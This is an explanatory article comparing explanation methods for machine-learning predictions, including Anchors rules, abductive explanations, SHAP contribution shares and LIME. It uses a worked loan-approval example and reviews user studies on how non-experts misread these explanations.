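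Coverage falls further near a decision boundary. "Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" gives an example in which the model predicted a 57% probability that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The rule had nine conditions, including the person's age range, occupation, country and marital status, so it applied to very few other people. The paper suggests that LIME's weights may be more useful in such cases, although readers may still apply them too widely.

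The opposite can happen when one outcome is very common. If a lender refused 98% of applicants, the empty rule could pass a 95% target, and A's explanation would contain no conditions. Alibi describes such results as typical of very imbalanced datasets.

### Rules without exceptions

A 95% target allows exceptions. An abductive explanation does not. It is a set of features whose values are enough to fix the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The name comes from abduction, a form of reasoning that starts with a result and looks for facts that would account for it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a definition that amounts to this for a model that assigns classes:

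for every possible case x: if x has the original values on all features in S, then prediction(x) = original prediction

The set S must also be minimal, which means that removing any feature from it would break the guarantee.

The standard procedure starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. After each removal, a solver searches for a counterexample, a case that keeps the remaining values but gets a different prediction. The feature goes back in if a counterexample exists and stays out otherwise.

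For A, with the same ranges as before (incomes from 15 to 65, debts from 0 to 40, and 0 to 20 years in the job), the solver finds a counterexample every time:

- Without the condition on income, an applicant with an income of 65 would score 116.
- Without the condition on debt, an applicant with no debt would score 66.
- Without the condition on years, an applicant with 20 years in the job would score 100.

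All three features therefore stay. For an applicant with an income of 20, a debt of 30 and 1 year in the job, the procedure would drop debt, because this applicant would score only 43 even with no debt.

The result for A is "income 30, debt 20 and 2 years in the job", which is correct but covers only applicants identical to A. Researchers therefore widen the values into ranges. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) defines an "inflated" explanation as one that gives each feature a range, where the prediction must hold for every combination of values within those ranges. The three rules proved above all meet this condition.

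The order of widening affects the result. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) describes a method that widens each feature as far as possible before moving on to the next. Starting with income, it would extend A's limit to just under 37, after which the other limits couldn't be widened, so debt would stay at 20 and years at 2. The paper's alternative widens every feature partway before extending any of them fully. Going halfway each time would give A an income of up to about 34.3, a debt of at least 16.5 and up to about 2.5 years in the job. On 12 datasets, the alternative covered up to 72.6% more cases on average, but took about 56% longer.

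Unlike Anchors, these methods need a complete mathematical description of the model. The check is fast for a linear model but can be very slow for more complex ones. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a faster version with a weaker guarantee, because it looks for counterexamples only in a sample. The rule "income at most 30, debt at least 20, years at most 7" might have no exceptions among 1,000 past applicants, but someone exactly at its limits would score 61 and receive a loan.

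Even the strict version depends on which cases count as possible. If nobody could have more than 6 years in the job, the procedure would drop job tenure from A's explanation, and the shorter rule on income and debt would have no exceptions.

### How often Anchors' rules have exceptions

Ignatiev and colleagues used a solver to check whether Anchors' rules for models made of many trees held in every possible case. They then repaired the rules that failed and shortened those with unnecessary conditions.

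| Dataset | Rules with at least one exception | Average conditions, Anchors | Average conditions after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Online loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

In one example, Anchors gave four conditions to explain why an animal classifier labeled a pit viper a reptile: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset also meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The corrected rule has six conditions, including a tail and no legs.

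These percentages are consistent with the high precision that Ribeiro and colleagues measured. The solver rejects a rule if it finds a single exception, even one with a combination of values that no real person has, whereas a precision of 95% allows one exception in 20 cases. A rule can therefore fail the solver's check and still be correct for almost everyone it is likely to be used on.

The original paper can be read more strictly, however. It describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter", before adding that the prediction is "(almost) always" the same. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that if the other features do not matter, the rule should qualify as an abductive explanation. A lender that uses Anchors should therefore write "almost always refused" instead of "refused", and state the rule's precision.

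### How bins and samples change a rule

The thresholds in an Anchors rule come from the edges of the bins. In the loan model, every extra thousand of income adds 2 points both below and above 30, so the model has no threshold there. If the nearest bin edge were 33, the rule could only include "income at most 33". Combined with a debt of at least 20 and at most 6 years in the job, this would allow scores up to 64, so the rule would have exceptions. The Alan Turing Institute lists among the method's limitations that binning can "create arbitrary thresholds".

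With quantile bins, the edges also depend on the other applicants in the lender's records. If richer applicants joined, the income edges would move up and A could receive a different threshold, even though neither A nor the model had changed. The rule would still be written in absolute values, but those values would depend on a comparison group, much as a contribution share does.

Bins that are too wide can make the precision target impossible to reach, because even a rule that uses all of A's bins may cover too many approved applicants. In that case, Alibi returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that missed the target, and a user who reads only the conditions would not notice that it missed.

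Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, compared five ways of cutting features into bins, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and coverage. For models that predict who survived the *Titanic*, the rules scored 0.93 and averaged 2.6 conditions with a method that uses the model's own predictions to place as few cuts as possible. With ten equally filled bins, they scored 0.33 and averaged 4.7 conditions. For models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, four equally filled bins did best, scoring 0.98. No method was best in every case, so an analyst has to test the bins on their own data.

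Exact methods can have the same problem. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) assumes that someone has already divided continuous features into a finite number of values. A proof then covers the divided data, so the result still depends on how the features were divided.

A rule's precision also depends on the sampled cases. Suppose the lender's records included another 40 approved applicants with low incomes, high debts and many years in the job. The rule "income at most 30 and debt at least 20" would then cover 240 people, 190 of them refused, and its precision would fall from 95% to 79%. The formula would be the same, but Anchors would probably reject the rule and add a condition on years.

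Delaunay found large effects of this kind in text, where a rule lists words that must be present. Anchors can alter a text by replacing words with a neutral placeholder or with other words of the same part of speech. For movie reviews, placeholders scored 0.98 to 1, against 0.35 to 0.52 for replacement words. For tweets, replacement words did better, scoring 0.56 to 0.85 against 0.27 to 0.44 for placeholders. These figures come from only ten texts per dataset, but the differences are large and consistent across four types of model.

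The search can also affect which conditions appear. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that the default software for text looks for the shortest rule instead of measuring coverage, because measuring coverage takes a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to cover more. In *A Sea of Words* (2022), the word "indie" appeared in four rules for a model that did not use it. The paper attributes this to the software's shortcuts, since an exhaustive search would never include such a word.

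## Can the two explanations disagree about the same prediction?

The two explanations can disagree because neither one determines the other. The same contribution shares fit many different rules, and vice versa. The explanations can even differ on which features mattered.

### Why neither can be worked out from the other

Suppose a second lender also approves loans at 60 points, but starts every applicant at 70. It takes off 10 points for an income below 35, 8 for a debt above 12 and 6 for less than 4 years in the job. Applicant A scores 46 here too. The average applicant scores 70, so A's contributions are again −10, −8 and −6, and both lenders would tell A "income 42%, debt 33%, years in job 25%". Behind these identical percentages, the two models treat A very differently:

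| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| A's income rises to 37 | 60, approved | 56, refused |
| A's debt falls to 6 | 60, approved | 54, refused |
| A reaches 7 years in the job | 61, approved | 52, refused |
| Which of A's values are enough for a refusal | All three together | Any two of the three |

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a list of attributions does not by itself provide a way to predict an output from an input. They contrast such lists with explanations that are themselves small models, such as a set of rules or a simple formula fitted around one case.

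A could calculate income's weight in the first lender's model if A also knew that the model was linear and had the average values and the contributions in points. The weight would be −10 / (30 − 35) = 2. The same calculation would give the wrong answer for the second lender, whose model has steps instead of a slope.

The shares can't be worked out from the rule either. Someone with an income of 25, a debt of 40 and 2 years in the job also meets A's rule (income at most 30, debt at least 20, years in job at most 6). This person's shares are 37% for income, 52% for debt and 11% for years in job, so the largest share is for debt, not for income as it is for A.

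### What would have changed the result

Applicant A may care less about either explanation than about getting the loan. The first lender would have approved A with any one of the three changes in the table: an income of 37, a debt of 6, or 7 years in the job.

None of these numbers appears in A's shares, which measure the distance to the average applicant, not to the cut-off. Bringing any one feature to the average would still have left A below the cut-off. An average income would have given A 56 points, an average debt 54, and an average time in the job 52.

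The rule doesn't contain them either. Its limit of 6 years is close to the 7 that A needs only because the rule uses most of A's 14-point gap on years in job. An equally valid rule from the previous section allows incomes up to 36 and years up to 2, so its income limit is close to the income figure, but its limit on years isn't useful. To find all three numbers, A would need three rules, each extending the limit on one feature as far as possible while keeping the other two at A's own values.

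Research on exception-free rules has a matching concept for this third question, called a contrastive explanation. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) defines it as a minimal set of features that would allow a different prediction if their values could change. At the first lender, A has three such sets, each with a single feature. At the second lender, A would have to change two features, and any two would do.

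The complete list of these sets determines the complete list of abductive explanations, the minimal sets of values that guarantee a prediction, and vice versa. A could therefore work out which features to change, though not by how much, if the lender sent every minimal rule rather than just one.

### A large score for a feature that no minimal rule needs

In this research, a feature is irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to none of the prediction's abductive explanations, and relevant otherwise. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, showed that an irrelevant feature can have the largest SHAP score.

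The main example has four yes/no features. It works like an alarm with a mute switch and three sensors, which sounds only if it is unmuted and exactly one sensor is on. In the case to be explained, the alarm is unmuted and silent, with all three sensors off. The only minimal rule for this result is "all three sensors off". The mute switch is irrelevant because the alarm stays silent when no sensor is on, whether or not it is muted.

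Now count sounding as 1 and silence as 0, and treat all 16 combinations of settings as equally likely. The alarm sounds in 3 of the 16, so the baseline is 3/16. The Shapley value of "unmuted" is the average change in the expected output when this fact becomes known:

| Sensors already known to be off | Average output before | Average output after learning "unmuted" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
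| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a weight of 1/4, which gives the mute switch 11/64, or about 0.17. The same calculation gives each sensor about −0.12. As contribution shares, the mute switch gets 32% and each sensor 23%, so the mute switch ranks first even though it is the one feature that made no difference to the silence.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every possible model with four yes/no features, except the two that always give the same output. In 62% of these models, an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one in at least one case. Across all the models, this happened in about 10% of cases, and an irrelevant feature had the largest score in fewer than 0.2%.

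Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, found the same problem in two decision trees published by others, one for a medical diagnosis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in 19.7% of the possible cases for the first tree and about 17% for the second. In five models they built from public datasets, this happened in 11.5% to 33.3% of the cases tested.

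The loan model has the same conflict. Applicant D has an income of 20, a debt of 30 and 1 year in the job. The procedure in the previous section drops debt for D. Income and years in job form D's only minimal rule, so debt is irrelevant. But compared with the average applicant, D's contributions are −30 for income, −18 for debt and −9 for years in job, so debt counts for twice as much as years in job, which the rule needs.

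The two explanations disagree more if the lender explains the decision about D instead of D's score. Giving the average applicant either D's income or D's debt would turn that applicant's approval into a refusal. With D's 1 year in the job, the average applicant would still be approved, with 61 points. Income and debt therefore get 50% each and years in job gets 0%, even though the rule uses income and years in job.

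### How far "SHAP answers a different question" goes

The obvious reply is that the two explanations measure different things, and Huang and Marques-Silva list this among the criticisms of their work. A SHAP score describes how much a feature's value changes the model's average output over some distribution of cases. Unmuted alarms sound in 3 of every 8 combinations and muted ones never do, so being unmuted raises the average. Likewise, a debt of 30 would have lost the average applicant the loan, even though D's other values made D's debt irrelevant.

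The mathematics supports this reply. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Shapley values are guaranteed to be zero only for a feature that never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. The mute switch changes the output whenever exactly one sensor is on, so SHAP is not guaranteed to score it zero. The critics also use "misleading" in a technical sense. Létoffé and colleagues apply it to any set of scores that gives an irrelevant feature a nonzero score or a relevant feature a zero. Their proof shows that the two measures differ, but it is not yet evidence that anyone draws a wrong conclusion.

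But advocates of Shapley values have made stronger claims for them. In an influential 2010 paper quoted by Marques-Silva and Huang, Štrumbelj and Kononenko say that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. Most readers would take "the prediction" to mean the one being explained, and the mute switch has no influence on that.

The scores are also a poor guide to changing the result. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a minimal set of changes that alters the prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. Someone who wants the alarm to sound has to turn on a sensor, and changing the top-ranked switch does not help.

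Another drawback of the reply is that it makes the explanation of one case depend on how common other cases are. If nine in ten alarms were unmuted instead of half, the mute switch's score would fall from 0.17 to 0.03, while each sensor's would stay at about −0.12. The switch would drop from first to last in magnitude, even though the alarm, its settings and its minimal rule would not change. The critics gave every combination of values equal probability, so their percentages do not measure how often the conflict occurs with realistic data. Using a fixed baseline instead may not help, since Huang and Marques-Silva report that it produced far more conflicts in their first experiments.

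Some of the counterexamples are weaker than the alarm. The smallest one that Létoffé and colleagues discuss has two yes/no features. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is on. When it is off, the output is 1.5 if the second feature is on and −0.5 if not. Suppose both are on. The first feature alone guarantees the output of 1, but its score is zero, because learning it raises the average from 0.75 to 1 if it comes first and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if it comes second. The second feature gets 0.25. This absurd-looking result disappears if the analyst explains whether the output equals 1 instead of the output itself, because the first feature then gets all of the credit. That remedy is natural when the outputs are category labels, as they are in several of the critics' examples. It doesn't help with the alarm, whose output is already a yes or a no.

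Relevance and the minimal rules it is based on depend on which cases count as possible. For example, if no applicant could have more than 16 years in the job, debt would become relevant for D. A feature is either relevant or not, so relevance cannot rank A's three features.

The reply is therefore a sound defence of the calculation, but it doesn't justify a lender in presenting the percentages as the decisive reasons for one applicant's result, which is how many people would read them. The critics have not softened their position. In the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) called rigorous explanation with SHAP, LIME or Anchors a "myth".

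### Percentages computed from rules

Several researchers, including the critics, have tried to keep the convenience of one number per feature while basing it on rules. The simplest version is formal feature attribution, which Cuartas Granada and colleagues define as

attribution of feature i = number of minimal rules that contain i / number of minimal rules

The percentages are based on a count of feature sets, so A's three rules, which use the same features with different limits, count as one set. All three features belong to that set, so each gets 100%. The percentages do not have to add up to 100.

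Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change what it averages. A set of features is worth 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not. The resulting scores add up to 1, and a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. D's income and years in job get 50% each, and debt gets 0%.

These two methods can disagree with each other as much as with SHAP. One patient in Huang and Marques-Silva's medical tree has four minimal rules. Petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) are enough on their own. So is the patient's age together with neck stiffness, age together with vomiting status, or age together with residential zone, seizures and headache. The last two columns below follow from those four rules:

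| Feature | Share of SHAP scores | Formal feature attribution | Shapley value from rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petechiae | 49% | 25% | 57% |
| Age | 41% | 75% | 26% |
| Neck stiffness, vomiting (each) | 4% | 25% | 7% |
| Zone | 0% | 25% | 1% |
| Seizures, headache (each) | 1% | 25% | 1% |

Formal feature attribution gives age by far the highest score because age appears in three of the four rules. Petechiae are enough on their own to determine the prediction, yet they get no higher a score than headache, which matters only in combination with three other facts. The rule-based Shapley value reverses the order of the top two features. Zone is relevant, but its SHAP score is exactly zero.

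Each column answers its own question:

- **Formal feature attribution:** in what proportion of the minimal rules for this prediction does the feature appear?
- **Shapley value from rules:** if someone revealed the patient's values one at a time in random order, how often would this value be the one that settles the prediction?
- **Banzhaf index from rules:** if a coin toss decided whether to reveal each of the other values, how often would adding this one settle the prediction? For this patient, the answer is 61% for petechiae and 39% for age.

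None of these questions involves an average patient, so the answers don't depend on one. The answers are still relative in one respect, because they compare features with each other and contain no thresholds. From "Income 100%", A would learn that every minimal rule includes income, but not which incomes lead to a refusal.

A score based only on whether a set of features guarantees the prediction also treats all sets that fall short as equally worthless. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) instead count how many prediction-changing cases each set rules out, using only cases that change a minimal set of features. In their example, any two of three features guarantee the prediction, so the simpler scores rate all three equally. But one prediction-changing case changes features 1 and 2, four change features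 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3. Splitting each case equally between the features it changes gives features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 36%, 21% and 43%, so feature 3 ranks first.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's feature rankings with those of nuSHAP, their tool for estimating rule-based Shapley values, using the same sampled cases for both. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top few features. Average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the iris result, although two rankings of four flower measurements will overlap a good deal by chance. For most of the larger datasets, the average was below 0.45, so replacing one kind of score with the other would often change which features a reader sees first.

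### LIME's ranges

LIME's standard display for tabular data looks like both kinds of explanation at once, a threshold rule with an importance score attached to each condition. For example, a user might see "24 < income ≤ 33" beside a negative weight for approval, with similar lines for debt ("11 < debt ≤ 22") and years in job ("1 < years ≤ 3").

The ranges come from the lender's records, not from the model's behaviour. By default, the software divides each numerical feature into four quantile ranges and prints the one that contains A's value. For each altered copy of A, it records only whether each feature is in the same range as A's. A feature's weight estimates how the prediction differs between copies inside that range and copies outside it.

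The line about income is therefore a relative explanation. Its comparison group is odd because it includes both copies with incomes below 24 and copies with incomes above 33, which change the score in opposite directions. A weight near zero could mean that income hardly matters, or that the effects of the lower and higher incomes cancel out.

The three ranges together do not guarantee a refusal either. Someone with an income of 33, a debt of 12 and 3 years in the job is inside all of them, but scores 63 and gets the loan. For an Anchors rule, the software would have tested how often the refusal holds within the ranges. LIME does not run that test, and the printed line does not show that its ranges are untested.

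## How can contribution percentages mislead a non-expert?

A lender can calculate contribution shares correctly and still leave an applicant with false beliefs about the decision, because shares omit information that readers need and readers often guess at what is missing. The experts who examined local SHAP charts for *The explanation dialogues* disagreed about this risk. One said that the charts made the model understandable, while two called them "possible cognitively misleading".

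Two more applicants, E and F, show what can go wrong. The baseline is again the average applicant, who scores 70.

| Applicant | Income, debt, years | Score and decision | Contributions | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 20, 2 | 46, refused | −10, −8, −6 | 42%, 33%, 25% |
| E | 34.5, 12.8, 3.8 | 67.6, approved | −1, −0.8, −0.6 | 42%, 33%, 25% |
| F | 40, 40, 4 | 52, refused | +10, −28, 0 | 26%, 74%, 0% |

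### Small gaps that look large

A and E receive the same three percentages, although the lender refuses A and approves E with 7.6 points to spare. E's income is only 0.5 below average and lowered E's score by 1 point, while A's income lowered A's score by 10. Yet E might read "income 42%" as a sign of a serious weakness.

The correct reading is 42% of a 2.4-point gap for E and 42% of a 24-point gap for A.

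A small gap from the average doesn't mean the decision was close, either. Applicant C missed the cut-off by only 2 points, but C's contributions were five times as large as E's.

Charts can also hide size, even when they print the contributions. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 46 people who had experience in machine learning or data science, most of whom had never used an explanation method such as LIME. The model sorted apartments into three price classes. Twenty-two participants saw SHAP charts and twenty-four saw LIME charts. They studied three explained examples, then answered four questions about each of two new cases. The model was less confident about the second case, which was closer to its decision boundary.

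Users gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. With SHAP, the average score fell from 8.18 for the first case to 5.55 for the second. With LIME, the scores of 5.42 and 6.0 did not differ significantly. SHAP's charts had long bars even when every contribution was small, and eight of the SHAP users said the changing scale had misled them.

The study used only one case of each type, in a fixed order, so something other than closeness to the boundary may have made the second case harder. The participants did not notice the difficulty. Of the 20 people the researchers asked, 15 said the first case was harder, but none of those 15 answered the questions about the second case correctly.

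### Features that counted in the applicant's favour

F's above-average income raised the score by 10 points, from 42 with an average income to 52. But if the refusal letter lists "debt 74%, income 26%", F would probably conclude that income was responsible for about a quarter of the refusal.

As with applicant B, the percentage correctly means that income accounts for 26% of all the movement up and down. That movement adds up to 38 points, although F's score is only 18 points below average. An applicant who doesn't know this might waste time checking whether the lender recorded too low an income.

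A plus or minus sign helps only if the reader knows which output it refers to. If the lender explained F's risk of default instead of F's score, a good income would have a minus sign, because it lowers the risk. A reader who assumes that plus means good would get every direction wrong.

The experiments described in this section used charts that show direction with signs, colours or bar position, so they do not measure how often people make this mistake with bare percentages. People shown only percentages can avoid it only by guessing the direction from the feature values.

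### Per cent of what?

A percentage sign invites the reader to supply a whole. For A, the whole is the gap of 24 points between A's score and the average applicant's, but a letter that just lists "income 42%" allows several other readings:

| What A might take "income 42%" to mean | What the loan model shows |
|---|---|
| Income makes up 42% of the score | Income adds 60 points to a score of 46, because debt then takes 20 away |
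| Income accounts for 42% of the decision | If the lender explains the decision instead of the score, each feature gets 33% |
| Income accounts for 42% of what A lacked for approval | A was 14 points short, and an average income would have added 10 of them, or 71% |
| A has a 42% risk of not repaying | The model produces a score and no probability |

None of these is correct. Income accounts for 10 of the 24 points between A and the average applicant, and a different baseline would change that figure.

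Contribution percentages are more confusing when the prediction is itself a percentage. *Making SHAP Rap* (Chromik, 2021) gives the example of an average prediction of 50% and an individual prediction of 75%. SHAP divides the difference of 25 percentage points among the features. If income had a share of 40%, it would account for 10 of those points. A customer who reads "default risk 75%, income 40%" could easily think that income had added 40 points to the risk.

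Professional training does not reliably prevent such mistakes. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) is the main evidence, though it is several years old. The researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with explanation charts, then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Each participant used either SHAP or a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and can display those curves. The model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and all participants had access to a tutorial.

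The survey asked what the axes of the charts represented. For charts of a single prediction, only 5.6% accurately described the contribution axis. Another 16.4% gave a correct but incomplete description, 23.4% showed only a superficial understanding, for example by repeating the axis title, and 54.6% did not understand the chart. People who misunderstood often thought the numbers were the model's predictions or the true outcomes in the data.

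These figures combine both tools. About half of the respondents also saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names, although this did not significantly affect how accurately people read the charts. Some respondents may have understood more than they wrote. Even so, a lender has little reason to expect that an applicant without a tutorial will work out the baseline from a percentage.

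Some of the 11 data scientists also compared charts with different scales as if the scales were the same. One noticed the different scales and called them a "cardinal sin of visualization", but many of the others missed them and misjudged the contributions.

### Reading the largest share as advice

Applicants often want to know what to change, and contribution percentages can mislead them into choosing the feature with the largest share. For F, years in job has a share of 0% because F's 4 years are exactly average, but three more years would raise the score to 61 and lead to approval. An extra 4 in income would also be enough, even though income already counted in F's favour.

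Non-experts can also mistake the sign of a contribution for advice. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a request for a higher credit card limit. All nine could rank the features on a SHAP chart and tell which had lowered the score. But four thought the size and sign of a contribution showed what would happen if the feature changed, and three read the signs as directions for improving the result.

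One participant reasoned that three features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". For A, following this reasoning would mean taking on more debt. A's debt contributed −8 because it was high, and every extra thousand would lower the score by another point.

The same researchers then ran an online experiment in which one group of 54 people saw only SHAP charts with a short note about what the charts convey. When the chart contained the answer, they answered 67.6% of questions correctly. Other questions were about what would happen if a feature increased, which single change would reach a target score, or whether a feature was the most important for all applicants. The correct response to these was "cannot tell from this explanation", but participants chose it only 28.7% of the time.

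That second figure measures how rarely people recognized the limits of the chart, not how often they were wrong about the model. Someone who answers that a higher income would raise the score may be using common sense and may well be right, but they mistakenly believe the chart confirms it.

A list of the features with the highest attribution scores can be useless as advice. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes how US lenders commonly send such lists to applicants they refuse. In one of its examples, a model refused a person credit, and SHAP highlighted four features. The person could not change some of them, such as age, and could not get approval by changing any of the others alone, such as the proportion of available credit in use. Changing either of two features that were not on the list, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, could have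 led to approval.

Their alternative score measures how often changing one feature would lead to the desired result, counting only changes the person could make. Suppose A could change income to any value from 15 to 65, change debt to any value from 0 to 40, or increase years in job to any value up to 20. If all values in each range were equally likely, 56% of the changes to income would lead to approval, compared with 15% for debt and 74% for years in job. Years in job, the feature with the smallest share, would therefore have the highest score. This score isn't complete advice either, because A would have to wait almost five years, but unlike the shares, it measures the effect of possible changes.

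Some people can't change a model's decision at all. Cheon and colleagues describe a model that refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. SHAP could still assign savings a share of the refusal for a 65-year-old applicant, who might then save for years without changing the decision.

*From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) describes a similar problem in insurance. A model predicted a loss ratio, a measure of expected losses, of 0.40 for one building, compared with an average of 0.32. Six of the ten features in the SHAP list were ones the policyholder could not change or, for the cause of damage, could not know in advance. The other four contributed about −0.002 in total, so the list did not show that the prediction could improve. Yet four recommended combinations of changes would have lowered the prediction to between 0.17 and 0.34.

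The list was somewhat helpful, since the largest contribution came from the type of basement, which three of the four recommendations would change. But the existing basement had already lowered the prediction by 0.041, so a policyholder who looked only for features that had raised the prediction would have left the basement alone, much as F might overlook income.

### Reading a contribution as a cause in the world

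A contribution describes how a model uses a value, not how the value affects a person's life or how changing it in reality would affect the other features. Suppose A finds a new job that pays 37, which would be enough for approval if nothing else changed. But starting a new job resets the years to zero, so A's score would be only 54. A would need an income of 40 to make up for the lost years.

A might also conclude from "years in job 25%" that changing jobs makes people worse at repaying loans. The percentage is not evidence of this. The lender's model may use years in job because it correlates with something else, such as age or savings. The percentage means only that A's 2 years, compared with the average of 4, lowered the model's score by 6 points.

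*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that mistaking attributions for causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. Most attribution methods calculate associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. They reveal causal effects only under certain assumptions about how the data arose. Researchers rarely state these assumptions, which hold even less often.

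Readers can invent a causal story for almost any pattern. For their 2020 study, Kaur and colleagues planted errors in the data, such as replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38. Only 4 of the 11 data scientists became suspicious. One of the others, who was using the generalized additive model, was unsure of the reason but accepted the pattern because "the explanation clearly shows it". In the survey, a SHAP user defended the model's treatment of widowed people by suggesting that they were more likely to inherit assets.

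Familiar feature names may encourage this. In a trial run for their 2023 experiment, Jalali and colleagues found that participants tended to rely on their own ideas about labels such as "crime rate" instead of reading the chart, so they replaced the names with F1 to F5 for the main experiment. A lender can't replace names like "income" and "debt", and people already have strong expectations about them.

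Some of those expectations hold for the loan model, where more income always helps, but they may not hold for a more complicated model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a hypothetical doctor who draws intuitive conclusions from SHAP values. Those conclusions depend on assumptions about the model that complex models may not satisfy.

### Reading one case as the lender's policy

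A may infer from "income 42%, debt 33%, years in job 25%" that the lender generally cares most about income. F, whose share for debt is 74%, would infer that it cares most about debt. Someone with an average income and debt who has just started a job would score 58, and their refusal letter would give 100% for years in job and 0% for the other two features.

All three letters would come from the same formula, so none of them shows the lender's general policy.

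*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study of this problem. It looked for an "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand a complex system until they have to explain it. Participants acted as private lenders on a loan platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the model's predicted risk of default. Red shading marked values that raised the risk above the 32% baseline, and blue shading marked values that lowered it. Participants could also load other requests and test invented ones.

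Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online. After exploring the table, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 and wrote down how they thought it worked. They then answered eight questions about its predictions. In six, they chose which of five ranges contained the predicted risk of a new request, and in two, they chose which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Finally, they saw their results and rated their understanding again.

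| | With moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-rating after exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Average self-rating after seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Participants who lowered their rating | 63% | 72% |
| Correct predictions, out of 8 | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Random guessing would have produced 1.86 correct answers, so participants had learned something, but much less than they thought. Six of them thought aloud as they worked. They understood the explanations of individual requests but had trouble judging whether a pattern applied more widely. For example, one concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk. The researchers observed that such conclusions often left out another feature that also affected the result.

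The online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing the predictions without explanations, and the explanations raised the average by only 0.42, so the study does not show that the explanations caused most of this overconfidence. Everyone who took the prediction test had already seen explanations, so the results also do not show whether the explanations made people better or worse at predicting. They do show that a feeling of understanding is poor evidence that someone can predict what the model will do.

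More information did not reliably solve the problem. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik added charts of each feature value's contributions across many cases, warnings about unusual contributions and explanations in plain language. Of the sixteen people who tried this version, six did worse than random guessing when they predicted the model's output, even though they could see the charts for the whole model. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is, and there was no comparison group.

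Later research has not settled how much attributions help. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews user studies in which some kinds of explanation improved people's predictions of a model's output, while others made no difference or were associated with worse predictions. It also notes that people often overestimate their understanding. If a lender asks customers whether its percentages are clear, some may therefore say yes even though they have misread them.

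## How can threshold rules mislead a non-expert?

A threshold rule is easier to check than a contribution percentage, because A can compare each limit with a payslip or a bank statement. But the rule covers only what happens inside its limits, and readers tend to guess what happens outside them. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) considers how each of twenty known biases might distort the reading of a rule. Its evidence comes from psychology experiments on other subjects, so it suggests which mistakes to expect, but not how often applicants make them.

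### Leaving the rule without getting the loan

A's rule lists the reasons for refusal as an income of at most 30, a debt of at least 20 and at most 6 years in the job. Suppose A takes on extra work, raises income to 31 and reapplies. The rule no longer covers A, but A's score is still only 48, so the lender refuses the loan again.

A has read "if" as "only if". Meeting all three conditions is enough for a refusal, but the lender also refuses many people who don't meet them all. In the invented records of 1,000 past applicants, the rule covers 160 of the 510 refusals. The lender also refused 350 of the 840 applicants outside the rule, or 42%. Once A's income passes 30, the rule gives no information about whether the lender will refuse A.

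Kliegr and colleagues illustrate the mistake with the rule "if trunk then elephant", which helps people recognize elephants but does not describe everything elephants have in common. They expect readers to treat such a rule as if it worked in both directions, and they connect this to a known confusion between a probability and its inverse. For A's rule, the lender refused 100% of the people who met the conditions, but only 31% of the people it refused met them. In one experiment Kliegr and colleagues cite, about half of the participants mostly gave estimates that matched the inverse of the probability they were asked for. Another study found that training in probability theory did not eliminate the confusion.

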